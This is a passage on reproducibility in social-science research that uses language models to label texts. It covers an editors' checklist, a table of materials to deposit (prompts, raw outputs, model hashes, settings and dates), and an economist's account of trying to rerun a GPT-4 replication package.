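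Transcripts fell one vote short of inclusion in the minimum standard, with 53 of the 54 votes needed. For annotation this is the most unfortunate omission, because transcripts are the closest item on the list to raw outputs, which are what a replicator has left after a model is retired. A researcher could meet the standard by fully describing a model that no longer exists, without providing any record of its answers.

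Michaelov and colleagues offer editors a shorter checklist, with three questions about the claims in a paper:

- Do any of the main claims depend on a model behaving in the same way beyond the tests in the paper?
- If so, has the author clearly identified the model, and is it stable and available for others to test?
- Has the author given enough information about the model to support the claim?

All three questions apply to a paper that claims a model can code manifestos. If the model is available only through an API, the answer to the second question is normally "no", and the author has to defend it. If the model is open-weight, a "yes" requires at least a link and a download date. The political scientist can answer "no" to the first question and skip the rest, because her claim is about the manifestos rather than the model. An editor who wants to cover studies like hers would do better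 to use GUIDE-LLM and also require authors to deposit raw outputs.

### What to deposit

The following list combines the advice of Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, Michaelov and colleagues, and GUIDE-LLM with the causes of variation described earlier.

| Deposit | What to include | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Texts and final labels | An identifier for each text, and every variable in the regression | Re-running the regression |
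| Hand labels | Each coder's label separately, and each text's probability of selection | Repeating the correction; judging another model |
| Codebook | The coders' instructions, with any changes | Labelling with another model or new coders |
| Prompt | The system message, examples, order of categories, answer format and grouping of texts, with a summary of variants tried | Regenerating the labels |
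| Raw outputs | The model's replies before a script turned them into labels, with probabilities if available | Checking how the script treated refusals and invalid answers |
| Model | The full snapshot name, or the repository, version and file hash, plus any adapter | Regenerating the labels |
| Quantization | The number of bits and the method | Regenerating the labels |
| Engine and settings | Name and version, temperature, seed, token limit and batch size | Regenerating the labels |
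| Host and hardware | The company or machine that ran the model, and the type of GPU | Explaining differences between runs |
| Dates | The download date, and the first and last days of labelling | Working out which version a provider was serving |
| Code | One script that runs every step in order, with software versions | Re-running everything |

A file hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file's contents. If even one weight differs, the hash will almost certainly differ too. A hash therefore identifies a model much better than a name does, since several quantized versions may share one name. If a licence prevents the researcher from depositing the weights, a replicator who finds a copy elsewhere can use the hash to check that it is the same file.

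Exact software versions are easy to overlook. In *Reproducibility in an AI World*, Vilhuber (2024), the data editor of the American Economic Association's journals, tried to run a replication package from 2023 that called GPT-4. The script stopped to wait for someone to type in an access key. Once he had fixed that, it failed because OpenAI's Python library no longer supported the command it used. He installed the old library and got an error message that the model did not exist or that he had no access to it, but the actual problem was that his account had no credit. When the script ran, the model returned a different list of 20 answers from the original.

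Most of Vilhuber's difficulties had nothing to do with the model, and he concludes that language models are "not special" for reproducibility, although they magnify the usual problems. Economists often neglect basics such as a main script that runs the rest of the code, which only 31 percent of 8,280 replication packages from about 20 leading economics journals had. But tidy code can't solve the problem of the different list at the end, and the comparison was possible only because someone had kept the original answers.

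Those answers are easy to save, since the raw outputs for 100,000 sentences, at a few words each, take up only a few megabytes. A model's weights are harder to store. Vilhuber warns that Hugging Face, where most researchers download open models, has no preservation policy, and he recommends academic repositories such as Zenodo and Dataverse for anything that has to last. He also says the tools for preserving files of 200 gigabytes or more are still at an early stage. Gemma 4 31B is smaller than that, at 62 gigabytes without quantization. The largest open-weight models are not, so a researcher who uses one may be able to deposit only its hash and a link, and rely on someone else to keep the file.
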